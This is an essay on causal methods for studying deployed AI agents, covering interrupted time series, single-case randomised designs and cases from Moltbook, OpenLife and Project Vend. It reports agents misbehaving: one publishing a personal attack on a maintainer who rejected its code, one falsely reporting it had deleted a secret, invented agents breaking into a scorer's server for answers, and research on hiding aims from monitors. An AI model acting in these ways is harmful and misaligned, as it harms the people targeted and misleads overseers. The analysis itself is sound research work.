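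If an agent mentioned what influenced it as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, it would fail to mention three out of four emails that changed its behaviour. The lack of a mention would therefore lower the odds that an email mattered by a quarter at most. A mention would be stronger evidence, as long as the agent does not routinely mention emails that make no difference. These figures come from early-2025 models answering short questions, and a newer model on a week-long task could mention its influences more or less often.

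A model's written reasoning may be more revealing when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, where they found that models had difficulty hiding a forbidden aim from a monitor when the task required them to write out intermediate steps. This suggests that a deployed agent's reasoning is a better guide to how it got a faulty program working than to why it ignored a stranger, a decision it can make without writing out any steps. Some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log may not contain the original text.

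An agent's explanation the next day is even weaker evidence, because the earlier conversation may no longer be in its context. In that case, when its owner asks why it deleted something yesterday, the agent reads the notes and composes a plausible answer, as an investigator would. The answer adds nothing to the notes unless the agent found a record the investigator missed.

Diaries written at the time are better evidence, but the agent chooses what to record and may get it wrong. Diaries can also influence what the agent does later. If an agent writes that a stranger was hostile, it will read that in later sessions and may avoid the stranger because of it, even if the diary misdescribed the first meeting.

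Investigators can usually check an agent's report of success against something outside the agent. Ash reported that it had deleted Natalie's secret, but the email was still on the provider's server. Tool results reveal many such errors, but a command can finish without an error and still not do what the agent intended, so checking the state of the mailbox or website afterwards is more reliable.

### Inferring a motive from many agents' records

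Agents' stated reasons are more useful when an investigator can compare them with what many agents did. In an invented example, 1,000 agents take a cybersecurity test, and 600 of them break into an outside company's server that holds the test's answers and the program that scores it. Many of the agents write that they wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. An investigator wants to know whether that was their motive or they wanted the answers.

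A claim about the agents' motive implies a claim about what would have changed their behaviour. If they broke in to understand the scorer, a full description of it at the start should have removed most of their reason to do so, but it would have made little difference if they wanted the answers. Records of what happened can't show directly what effect a description would have had, but the two motives should show up differently in them. An agent looking for answers should search for them, copy any it finds and submit them, while one trying to understand the scorer should spend its time on the scoring rules and might not take answers within its reach.

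The investigator can check whether the 400 agents that stayed out had read different things from the 600, a comparison that a single agent's log doesn't allow. But if the agents could message one another, the 600 agents' stated reasons are not independent evidence of a shared motive, since many of them could have taken the same reason from one early message.

### A rejected contribution and an angry blog post

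Even a good public record may leave out the operator's part in an episode. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was responding to a request for a small speed improvement, which the project had marked as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice.

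The link between the rejection and the post is about as clear as one can be in an open deployment. The post named Shambaugh, discussed his decision and appeared soon after it. The post very probably would not have existed if he had accepted the code.

It was much less clear who had decided to attack Shambaugh. Before anybody had claimed the agent, he set out two possibilities in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the dispute. A person might have told the agent to write the piece, or put an instruction to retaliate in its SOUL.md. Or the agent might have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity as a helpful programmer, drawing on the file's default instructions to "have opinions" and be resourceful. He thought it self-evident that an AI had written and uploaded the text, but accepted that a human order was "entirely possible".

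Shambaugh then asked for help analysing the agent's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share their code. He reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He regards this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was directing every step, since few people could keep that up for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence that no one stepped in at the eighth hour, because an operator could have sent one angry instruction and left the agent to carry on, and the public activity would look almost the same. Eight hours after Tuesday evening is early on Wednesday, when an operator in the same time zone would probably have been asleep, but Shambaugh did not know who or where the operator was.

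The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw in its own virtual machine, and that the operator had told it to create scheduled jobs that checked GitHub for mentions of the agent. It also reports that the operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises Shambaugh's post about the operator, describes the supervision as minimal.

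The scheduled jobs explain how the agent could have learned of the rejection without anyone telling it. The operator's denial is weaker evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack would also have good reason to deny it.

| What the operator did | How the rejection led to the post | What else would probably have prevented it | What it suggests about other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the post | It annoyed the operator, who told the agent to respond | No order | Some agents will write a personal attack when told to |
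| Wrote a standing instruction to retaliate | It met the condition in the instruction | A different SOUL.md | Agents with similar instructions may do the same |
| Gave no such instruction | The agent read the closure and responded from its persona, its task and its model's habits | A different persona or model, or a person approving posts | An ordinary set-up can produce an attack that nobody asked for |

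The rejection is a cause of the post in every row, so establishing that link does not show which row is right. Shambaugh wrote that the difference between bad actors and poorly supervised agents matters little, because either can harm people in the same way. That is reasonable for someone who has just been the target. But a developer who wants to prevent the next case needs to know which row is right, because teaching models to refuse orders to attack people would do little about an agent that attacked without being ordered to.

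The operator also rotated between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. One model might have written the code and another the attack, so an investigator needs to know which model was running when the agent wrote the post. Testing the wrong one would reveal little about this episode. The agent's session log for those eight hours would show which model wrote the post and whether the operator had sent an order. Dated versions of SOUL.md would show whether it already contained an instruction to retaliate.

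## Before-and-after comparisons when a running system changes

Operators often change a deployed agent's model, prompt or limits on a known date. Researchers who were already measuring the agent's behaviour can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare the behaviour before and after. Comparing only the two averages can mislead, because the behaviour may already have been rising or falling.

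### Level, slope and the old trend

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure the same outcome at regular intervals before and after a change. They fit a line to the earlier measurements and extend it past the change as the counterfactual, assuming that the old trend would have continued. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls the design arguably the "next best" approach when researchers cannot assign a change at random.

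The usual regression equation is:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

In the invented example below, an operator rewrites an agent's prompt on day 20, and the outcome is the number of unprompted messages the agent sends each day.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Yₜ | The outcome on day T | Messages that day |
| β₀ | The level on day 0 | 10 |
| β₁ | The daily rise or fall under the old trend | +0.5 |
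| T₀ | The day of the change | 20 |
| Xₜ | 0 before the change and 1 from then on | 1 from day 20 |
| β₂ | The jump in level at the change | +6 |
| β₃ | The change in slope after it | −0.2 |

On day 30, the old trend alone would give 25 messages. The equation gives 25 + 6 − 2 = 29, so the estimated effect of the new prompt that day is four messages. Even if the new prompt had done nothing, the average for days 20 to 39 would have been ten messages higher than for days 0 to 19, because the agent was already becoming more active.

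*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally gave the equation without T₀, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in a 2020 corrigendum. In the uncorrected version, β₂ is the gap between the two lines on day 0, which is 10 in this example, rather than the true jump of 6.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues use Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, as their worked example. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimate that admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11 per cent. They could decide in advance to look for a sudden drop because there was medical evidence that the acute effects of smoke wear off quickly. They warn against choosing the shape of the effect after seeing the data, because a flexible enough model will fit an effect to random fluctuations.

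Anything else that changed at about the same time can still distort the comparison. Italian hospitals were also adopting a new blood test for heart damage during those years, which could have changed how many events they recorded. Short series are also a problem, because neighbouring days tend to resemble each other and seven daily counts therefore contain less information than seven independent measurements.

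### What a comparison group adds

Researchers can avoid mistaking the effects of simultaneous events for those of the change by following a group that the change did not reach. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits*, for example, used Scotland as a comparison for a health reform that applied only in England. An event that affected hospitals across Britain should have changed the Scottish figures too.

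The simplest calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change. As *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* explains, this assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the intervention.

When no single group resembles the treated one, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of several other groups. They choose the weights so that the combination closely tracks the treated group before the change, then check whether the two diverge afterwards. *Synthetic control methodology as a tool for evaluating population-level health interventions* (Bouttell, Craig and colleagues, 2018) describes the method.

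If the operator makes a second change later, researchers can add terms for it to the regression, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* shows. But if two changes happen on the same day, the before/after indicator X switches from 0 to 1 at the same moment for both, and no regression on that series can separate their effects.

### Six changes to Moltbook's instruction files

Moltbook's operators could change the behaviour of many agents at once by editing a few text files. Agents fetched heartbeat.md each time they visited the site and worked through it as a checklist. skill.md described what agents could do on the site, and rules.md set limits.

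Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 copies of these files, dated 30 January to 5 March 2026, from the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages. The copies show six changes. For each change, the researchers compared averages for the seven days before and the seven days after, though they had only four days of data after the last change. They conclude that hard constraints such as limits and filters change behaviour at once, while agents ignore soft guidance such as "upvote good posts" until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

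| Change | Reported result | What else happened in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January: at most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | The security breach and shutdown; data collection had begun four days earlier |
| 5 February: visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median wait for a first comment up from 36 to 51 seconds | The shutdown, just before; the caps on new agents, three days later |
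| 8 February: caps on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions down 88% | A surge in posting on 11 and 12 February |
| 14 February: no crypto promotion in m/general, the largest community | Crypto posts there down 83% | The same surge, just before |
| 25 February: a maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts up 160%; share flagged as spam up 87% | The new checklist, about four days later |
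| About 1 March: a new checklist | Posts down 48% | The surge that followed 25 February |

None of the six comparisons has a full week both before and after the intervention without another recorded change. The researchers also compare averages without estimating slopes, although activity on the new site was rising and falling very quickly.

The dates are approximate too, because an archived copy shows only that an edit happened sometime after the previous copy, and the researchers had just two copies of rules.md. Agents also did not all receive an edit at the same time. New agents copied the four-hour interval into their own HEARTBEAT.md, according to an early version of the instructions on skills.cat. Agents that joined before 5 February may have kept visiting every four hours until something prompted them to update the file. If so, they would have made a useful comparison group for the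 change to 30 minutes.

### Why new agents stopped commenting

The caps of 8 February limited each agent to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. Average first-day actions per agent fell from 32.91 to 3.96, but average posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57. Almost all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4 if actions consist of posts and comments.

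A limit of 20 comments a day does not easily explain an average of 0.4. If new agents had been obeying the earlier limit of 100, lowering it to 20 would have cut each agent's total by at most four-fifths, leaving an average of nearly six. For the new limit to explain the whole fall, a few new agents must have been breaking the earlier limit by writing many hundreds of comments each.

Agents older than a day were exempt from the caps, but they appear to have stopped commenting too. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that site-wide comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February and fell below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The caps cannot explain that drop, and whatever caused it probably also reduced comments by new agents.

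A different kind of agent may have been arriving. New agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the caps to 68,629 in the week after, while posts surged to 148,897 a day. Over the whole study, 64 per cent of posts in m/general were automated messages for minting crypto tokens. Accounts created to mint tokens would post a few times and have no reason to comment, which matches the figures for new agents.

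The crawler might also have missed comments during those days. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) uses the Moltbook Observatory Archive, which passively recorded activity on the site. If the archive's comment counts cover the same dates, comparing them with the crawler's would show whether the collapse was real.

New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, which would be impossible if all of them had kept to the limit of three. Moltbook may have published the limit without enforcing it on its server. The researchers may also have defined "first day" differently from Moltbook. If they counted from an agent's first visible action and Moltbook counted from registration, the limit would no longer have applied to an agent that registered on Monday and first posted on Wednesday. The data also include posts that agents deleted or that failed verification, which Moltbook might not have counted.

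A small share of agents exceeding the three-post cap would be enough to raise the mean to 3.57. If 99 per cent of new agents made exactly three posts, the other 1 per cent would need to average 60. A chart of how many agents made one, two, three, or more than three posts would be much more informative than the mean, because an enforced cap should leave many agents at exactly three and almost none above.

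### How much the crypto filter did

The "filter" of 14 February was a one-sentence instruction in skill.md for agents not to post "cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam" in m/general. Crypto posts in m/general fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that total volume declined at the same time.

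The reported figures allow a rough comparison with posts on other subjects, which the instruction did not mention. Dividing the crypto counts by the crypto shares gives about 59,400 posts a day in m/general before the change and 11,700 after it. Posts on other subjects therefore fell from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or by 79 per cent. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual figure of 4,167 is 18 per cent lower, which is a better estimate of the instruction's effect than the total fall of 83 per cent in crypto posts.

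Most of the fall probably came from the end of the posting surge, since the "before" week included both of its peak days. Even the 18 per cent figure is uncertain, because crypto posts and other posts might have declined at different rates anyway.

The instruction could also have had a larger but slower effect. In the week before 25 February, the crypto share of m/general had fallen to 15.1 per cent. A model with a slope term could have detected such a gradual decline, which the weekly averages partly hide. But the share then jumped to 53.1 per cent in the week after 25 February, although the researchers report no repeal of the instruction. Swings this large make it hard to attribute the earlier decline to the instruction.

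The researchers could also compare m/general with other communities on the site, where the instruction did not apply. They could use a weighted average of those communities (a synthetic control) whose crypto share matched m/general's before 14 February. They would have to check whether agents had moved their crypto posts into those communities, because the comparison would then overstate how much the instruction reduced crypto posts overall.

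### Did hard limits work and soft guidance fail?

The first change, the comment limit of 31 January, is the clearest counterexample to the paper's conclusion because it was a hard constraint and had no visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents hid the effect in the aggregate figures, which is possible. But the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, so it was not waiting 20 seconds between comments unless most of its actions were posts.

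Two of the supposed hard constraints, the crypto instruction and a line in the new March checklist ("Do NOT post just because it's been a while"), were only wording. The researchers class the checklist line as a volume suppressor and credit it with the 48 per cent fall in posts, but an agent could ignore it as easily as advice to upvote. If researchers call an instruction a constraint when behaviour changes and guidance when it does not, it is circular to conclude that constraints change behaviour and guidance does not.

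The 48 per cent fall might have happened without the new checklist. Posting had just risen from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and even after the fall it was 17,616 a day, 45 per cent above where it had started. Falls of this size are not unusual on such a site. Posting had already fallen by about 92 per cent between the peak of 11 and 12 February and the week before 25 February, and the only instruction change recorded in between was the one about crypto in m/general. The researchers also put the redesign at about 1 March but split the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine captured it, so part of their "before" period probably came after the change.

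The changes of 25 February do not obviously explain the 160 per cent rise. A maths puzzle should discourage posting, if anything, and the looser rules on following do not include an instruction to post more. Moltbook may also have been using the puzzle before its instructions mentioned it. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that skill.md introduced the puzzle on 25 February, but 60.3 per cent of posts in the previous week already had "verified" status.

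The new checklist contained two better tests of whether an explicit step changes behaviour. Its first priority for agents was replying to activity on their own posts. The share of threads in which the original author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Another step was to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, but the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent.

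These results give little support to the idea that agents carry out whatever the checklist includes. The researchers say the reply instruction needs more time to show an effect, but they accept the same four days as enough to show the fall in posts. Replies and votes do need a longer period, since threads started in the final days had less time to collect them. With so little data, the instruction could have worked without a visible effect in these figures.

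The evidence about soft guidance also lacks a baseline for upvoting. Advice on upvoting was in skill.md well before the new checklist, and agents rarely upvoted comments, so the advice did not produce much upvoting. Whether agents ignored it is unclear, because they might have upvoted even less without it and there is no earlier period without the advice to compare against.

Still, edits to these files plausibly changed what agents did, since agents fetched the files to follow them. The before-and-after figures do not measure the size of any effect or show that limits work better than advice. To compare the two, Moltbook's operators could have enforced a limit for some agents and only recommended it to others over the same days.

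### OpenLife's four marked changes

Masumori and colleagues are more cautious about their own deployment. They chart the six OpenLife agents' Discord messages day by day and mark four changes to the system:

- the removal of instructions that discouraged autonomy, in late April
- the merging of each agent's separate sessions into one record
- the start of the basic income, on 9 May
- a rework of the agents' "cognitive input"

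They describe the markers as "temporal, not causal".

Spontaneous messages rose steeply after the first two changes, which the researchers discuss together. They removed the clause against self-preservation and relabelled the transcripts, but they also ended the agents' habit of staying silent when idle and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They think this reframing plausibly drove much of the shift, and they decline to separate its effect from emergence.

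The simplest explanation may be that the agent lost its habit of silence. An agent that no longer has a reason to keep quiet will send more unprompted messages whether or not it has developed aims of its own. It might already have been working on its own projects without announcing them. The chart could not show whether the agent had become more active or more talkative.

The researchers' session transcripts could show whether the agents started more tasks on their own or mainly talked more, because they include work that the agents never mentioned on Discord. For each week, the researchers could calculate how often an agent started a task after a heartbeat that arrived when nobody had asked for anything. If that share was already rising before late April, the earlier trend explains part of the increase. If it stayed flat while messages rose, the agents were mainly talking more. Unlike the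 fifteen-minute rule, this measure would not depend on how busy the channels were.

Separate figures for each agent would also help, because the published chart pools agents that joined at different times. If memory and experience produced the spontaneity, it should increase with an agent's age. If the new prompt produced it, an agent that started with that prompt should be about as spontaneous in its first week as the older agents were that same week. The team could make this comparison if any agent joined after the change.

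The git history might also supply a comparison group. If sami lost the old prompt text on its fifth day, as it reported, any agents that kept the text until late April could show what would have happened without the change.

If the same edit removed the clause and introduced the new description of the agents, the researchers could not use any of these records to separate the effects of the two changes. To do that, they would have had to make the changes on different days or in different agents.

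The basic income began about two weeks after the prompt changes, which leaves few days for estimating the trend under the new prompt. It also limited how much the agents could spend each day. They then sent fewer messages, which could be because of that limit or because they no longer risked running out of funds.

Masumori and colleagues also measured how easily software could tell the agents apart by their writing. In text the agents produced without an incoming message, this distinctness rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May. In Discord conversation, it stayed near zero. Because the prompt changes affected both kinds of writing, the contrast suggests that the new wording did not simply make everything the agents wrote more distinct. But the agents were discussing the same subjects in conversation, which could have hidden differences between them. The rise also spanned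 the first three marked changes and occurred while each agent was accumulating its own memories.

### Project Vend: a new model, new tools and a new boss

Bundled changes are just as common in commercial deployments, where the aim is to improve the agent, not to find out why it improved. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that in the first phase the agent, nicknamed Claudius, sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and lost money.

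In the second phase the shop did much better, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists what had changed:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, notes, email, control of prices | Also a customer database, a browser, payment links, reminders and a constant view of what each item had cost |
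| Supervision | No manager | An AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on discounts |
| Business | One shop | Four machines in three cities, and a second agent selling custom merchandise |

The company also rewrote the instructions, and says the phases had no clear boundary because it kept changing the system throughout. The changes together probably helped, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the old model would have made a profit with the new tools, or the new model with the old ones.

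The evidence on whether the CEO helped is mixed. After its introduction, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite the CEO.

Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts might have fallen even without the CEO or the new prompt. The share of discount requests that Claudius granted would be a better measure than the number of discounts, because it does not depend directly on how many people ask. That share could still change if the most persuasive employees lost interest first.

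Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering one of its most effective changes. It could test this more closely with the shop's logs than with the profit figures. If Claudius sometimes skipped the check, Anthropic could compare the margins on quotes made with and without it, for similar products in the same weeks and with the same model.

Comparing behaviour over a short period can mislead, as an incident from the first phase shows. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anyone who compared only the day before with the day after would have concluded that the employee's objection had ended the discounts.

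Anthropic later gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* both the phase-one and phase-two versions to test. This removes one confounder, since the same group of people could try to get free goods from each version. But the versions differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any single change.

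## Planned withdrawal, staggering and random timing in a live deployment

Anthropic could not tell which of its changes to Claudius had worked, because it made many of them together and left most of them in place. A researcher with a single running agent can learn more by making one change, undoing it and making it again on dates she chose beforehand. Psychologists and doctors use this method, called a single-case design, to find out what a treatment does for one person. The agent stays on the open internet throughout, and the researcher compares its behaviour with and without the change.

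### Withdrawing a change and reintroducing it

Drug-safety specialists use the same reasoning about side effects. If a patient develops a rash after starting a medicine, the doctor stops it and watches whether the rash clears. If it does, and the reaction was mild enough to risk again, the doctor may restart the medicine to see whether the rash returns. A rash that clears once might have cleared anyway, but one that comes and goes with the medicine is unlikely to be a coincidence.

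Psychologists write A for a baseline phase and B for a phase with the intervention. *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets standards for studies built from these phases. It was written for the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government body that reviews evidence on education. An AB study fails the standards because one unrelated event at about the time of the change could explain the result. An ABAB study can pass because the condition changes three times, and an unrelated cause would have to come and go on the same dates to explain the result.

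By convention, a study needs at least three demonstrations of an effect. Kratochwill and colleagues say there is "no formal basis" for this rule, but a rough calculation shows why it is sensible. If unrelated events shifted an agent's behaviour in the predicted direction at one switch in five, independently each time, they would produce all three shifts in only 0.8 per cent of studies. Under the standards, three demonstrations with no failures count as strong evidence, and three with at least one failure count as moderate. Each phase should also have at least five measurements, and a second person should score a fifth of them.

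Withdrawing an intervention can reveal its effect only if that effect fades afterwards. In OpenLife, sami kept its new name and its new SOUL.md, and it would presumably have kept them even if the researchers had brought back the five-minute heartbeat. The wakings could still have contributed to both changes. For lasting effects, Kratochwill and colleagues recommend staggering the start of the intervention across several cases. A researcher with only one agent could measure an outcome that can rise and fall, such as how many lines about itself the agent rewrites each day.

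A researcher can also add a condition that tests a rival explanation. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a study of eight adults with severe intellectual disabilities. In the intervention (B) phases, a computer played ten seconds of sound and pictures that the person liked whenever it recorded a response. In an extra phase, it played them regardless of what the person did. People responded more often in the B phases than in the extra phase, so the stimulation alone did not explain the effect.

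A similar phase would help with the heartbeat, because frequent waking also costs money. At the price sami reported, about two cents a waking, a five-minute heartbeat would cost about $5.30 a day more than an hourly one. The agent's behaviour might change because it is short of money rather than because it wakes more often. To separate the two effects, the researcher could run some phases with an hourly heartbeat and still deduct the extra $5.30 a day.

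### A randomisation test for the heartbeat

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether frequent waking makes an agent rewrite its description of itself. She divides 36 days into twelve three-day blocks and randomly assigns six to a five-minute heartbeat and six to an hourly one. Because the shorter interval gives the agent twelve times as many chances to edit its files, she counts only the edits made in a daily evening session, which is held in both conditions and invites the agent to update SOUL.md. She ignores the first day of each block because the old heartbeat may still have an effect and the new one may take time to have one.

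In this invented example, the agent changes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11 lines in the six five-minute blocks, a total of 46. It changes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 lines in the hourly blocks. If the heartbeat made no difference at all, the agent would have changed the same number of lines in each block whatever the lots had decided, and only the labels on the blocks would be different. The number of ways to choose six blocks out of twelve is:

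12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

Three of these 924 choices give a total of 46 or more. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this far in the predicted direction if the heartbeat did nothing, is therefore 3/924, about 0.003. The smallest p-value possible with this design is 1/924, about 0.001, which the researcher would get if the five-minute blocks had the six highest counts.

This test needs fewer assumptions than the regression for an interrupted time series. Bulté and Onghena (2008) point out that it does not require a random sample. It also does not require the old trend to continue or one day's behaviour to be independent of the next day's, because the probabilities come from the draw, not from a model of the agent. But the researcher has to follow the draw. If she postpones a five-minute block because the agent is having a bad week, the 924 choices no longer match what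 could have happened.

The draw may by chance put most of the five-minute blocks near the beginning, when a new agent may be most inclined to revise itself. The p-value accounts for this, but such a trend would make a real effect harder to detect. The researcher could instead pair neighbouring blocks and toss a coin within each pair. This spreads both conditions evenly over the 36 days but leaves only 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.016.

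If she cannot undo the change, she can still randomise when it begins. Levin, Ferron and Gafurov credit this procedure to Eugene Edgington in *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs*, and Michiels and Onghena review its advantages and pitfalls in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs* (2018). With 20 possible start days, the smallest p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. She gets that value only if the measured change is larger for the true start day than for any of the other 19, which is difficult because neighbouring start days divide the data in almost the same way. A second agent with its own random start day would raise the number of combinations to 400 and lower the smallest p-value to 0.0025.

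The researcher should also choose her analysis before the draw. In an N-of-1 trial, a patient receives different treatments in random order over several periods. Daza describes one in which two researchers tested on themselves whether short sleep raises blood glucose. The trial had eight three-day periods. Each treated period began with a night of at most four hours' sleep, followed by two longer nights for recovery. Only one researcher produced enough data to analyse. The first analysis found a small rise in blood glucose after short nights, with a p-value of 0.023, but when the researchers adjusted their model, the p-value became 0.66. With so few periods, a reasonable change to the model removed the finding.

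### Staggering a change across several agents

With six agents, a researcher can make a lasting change and still have a comparison at each step. Suppose all six start with an hourly heartbeat, and every five days she permanently switches one of them to a five-minute heartbeat. If each agent starts rewriting itself soon after its own switch, while the agents not yet switched carry on as before, a single outage cannot explain the pattern. An update to one model would not explain it either, because it would affect every agent on that model on the same day.

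The order of the switches should be random. Operators tend to start with the agent in most trouble, and Kratochwill and colleagues warn against choosing the order by need. Six agents can switch in 6! = 720 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or about 0.0014. To calculate the p-value, the researcher adds up how much each agent changed at its switch date. She then compares this total with the totals for the other 719 orders, using the dates on which each agent would have switched. The standards allow a staggered design with as few as three agents, but three agents can switch in only six orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17.

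Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019), in *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, oppose applying the standards' minimum number of measurements to staggered studies. Five measurements are usually easy to collect from an agent that keeps its own logs, but waiting for them is harmful if the agent is doing damage in the meantime. Kratochwill and colleagues allow shorter phases for people who are injuring themselves, and the same exception would make sense for an agent that is deleting its owner's files.

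Staggering is less reliable if the agents talk to one another. The OpenLife agents shared a Discord server and passed on warnings, so the first agent to get a five-minute heartbeat might have complained about it to the other five. If those five then began writing about waking, their writing would change less when their own heartbeats switched, and the effect would look smaller than it was. A low p-value would still be evidence that the change affected at least one agent, but it would not show that each agent responded to its own heartbeat.

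The researcher could put the agents on separate servers, but that would remove the society that Masumori and colleagues wanted to study. Or she could switch the whole group together in random blocks, which keeps the society but leaves her with one case instead of six.

### Memory and other carry-over

A line in MEMORY.md can stay there indefinitely, whereas a drug leaves the body on a fairly predictable schedule. An agent that woke every five minutes during its first block may still write about it in its fourth. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that language agents overgeneralize from benign interactions, and its method could measure such carry-over. In that method, an agent deals with a user and writes a note about them, then later receives an unrelated task preceded by either the note or the full earlier transcript. Comparing the two conditions would show whether the note or the transcript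 causes more carry-over.

Daza gives a model for outcomes with carry-over:

Yₜ₊₁ = β₀ + β₁Aₜ + β₂Aₜ₋₁ + β₃AₜAₜ₋₁ + error

In the heartbeat study, Aₜ is 1 if the current block has a five-minute heartbeat and 0 if it has an hourly one, Aₜ₋₁ is the same for the previous block, and Y is the number of lines the agent changes. β₁ is the effect of the current heartbeat, β₂ is what the previous one leaves behind, and β₃ is how much the previous heartbeat alters the effect of the current one. If these are 4, 3 and −2, the agent changes this many extra lines compared with two hourly blocks in a row:

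| | Hourly now | Five-minute now |
|---|---|---|
| Previous block hourly | 0 | 4 |
| Previous block five-minute | 3 | 5 |

A five-minute block adds four lines after an hourly block but only two after another five-minute block. If each heartbeat is equally likely in every block, the average effect is three lines. An operator who adopted the five-minute heartbeat permanently would see an increase of five lines, so the trial's estimate would be correct for one block but too low for a lasting change.

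Researchers can limit carry-over and other interference, but most of the precautions make the deployment less like an ordinary one.

| Precaution | What it guards against | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured "washout" days after each switch | Open conversations and recent notes from the last block | Small, but long-term memory survives |
| Restoring the same memory snapshot before each block | Anything the agent wrote down in earlier blocks | The agent forgets people who remember it |
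| Running a separate copy for each condition | One condition affecting the other through memory | The copies need different accounts, and may meet |
| Pinning the versions of the model and framework | An update that coincides with a switch | Ordinary agents do get updates |
| Locking the setting under test | The agent changing its own condition | Removes a choice the agent would normally have |

In OpenClaw, a daily note from the last day of one block stops loading automatically on the second day of the next. One washout day is therefore enough to remove it, unless the agent has copied its content into the washout day's note or into MEMORY.md.

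Restoring a snapshot removes more, but the snapshot has to include all of the agent's memory. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's memory was a network of 2,690 items with 10,210 links, separate from its text files. Other agents would also notice the change. Masumori and colleagues report that the OpenLife agents sign records of one another's memory states to show that each is still the same individual. An agent restored to last month's memory would no longer match its latest signed record, and the others might treat it as an impostor.

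Pinning the model version matters much more when a study has only one switch than when it has many random blocks, because an update is unlikely to coincide with a random pattern of many assignments. The provider may retire the pinned version before the study ends.

An agent that can set its own heartbeat interval, as the OpenLife agents eventually could, might lengthen a five-minute interval. A researcher who does not want to lock the setting can compare blocks by the interval she assigned, even if the agent changed it. Medical trials handle patients who stop taking their pills the same way. Comparing blocks this way estimates the effect of assigning a five-minute interval, which will usually be smaller than the effect of waking every five minutes.

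An agent whose heartbeat keeps changing may also infer that it is being tested. The schedule can't be hidden from the agent the way a placebo hides a treatment from a patient, because the agent can read the time of each waking. The researcher can still keep mentions of the study out of the agent's files and keep the schedule from the people who talk to it. The people who score the agent's writing should not know which block a text came from.

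### Experiments on live agents so far

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes several long randomised trials on people who use AI, lasting between three and twelve weeks. Comparable work on live agents is scarce, and nobody appears to have published a study that randomly switches a live agent's condition back and forth.

The closest study is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* by Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026). They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each about 400 times. One agent had the default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four had a different model and four had a different AGENTS.md. Because all thirteen ran at once, a change to the site would have reached all of them.

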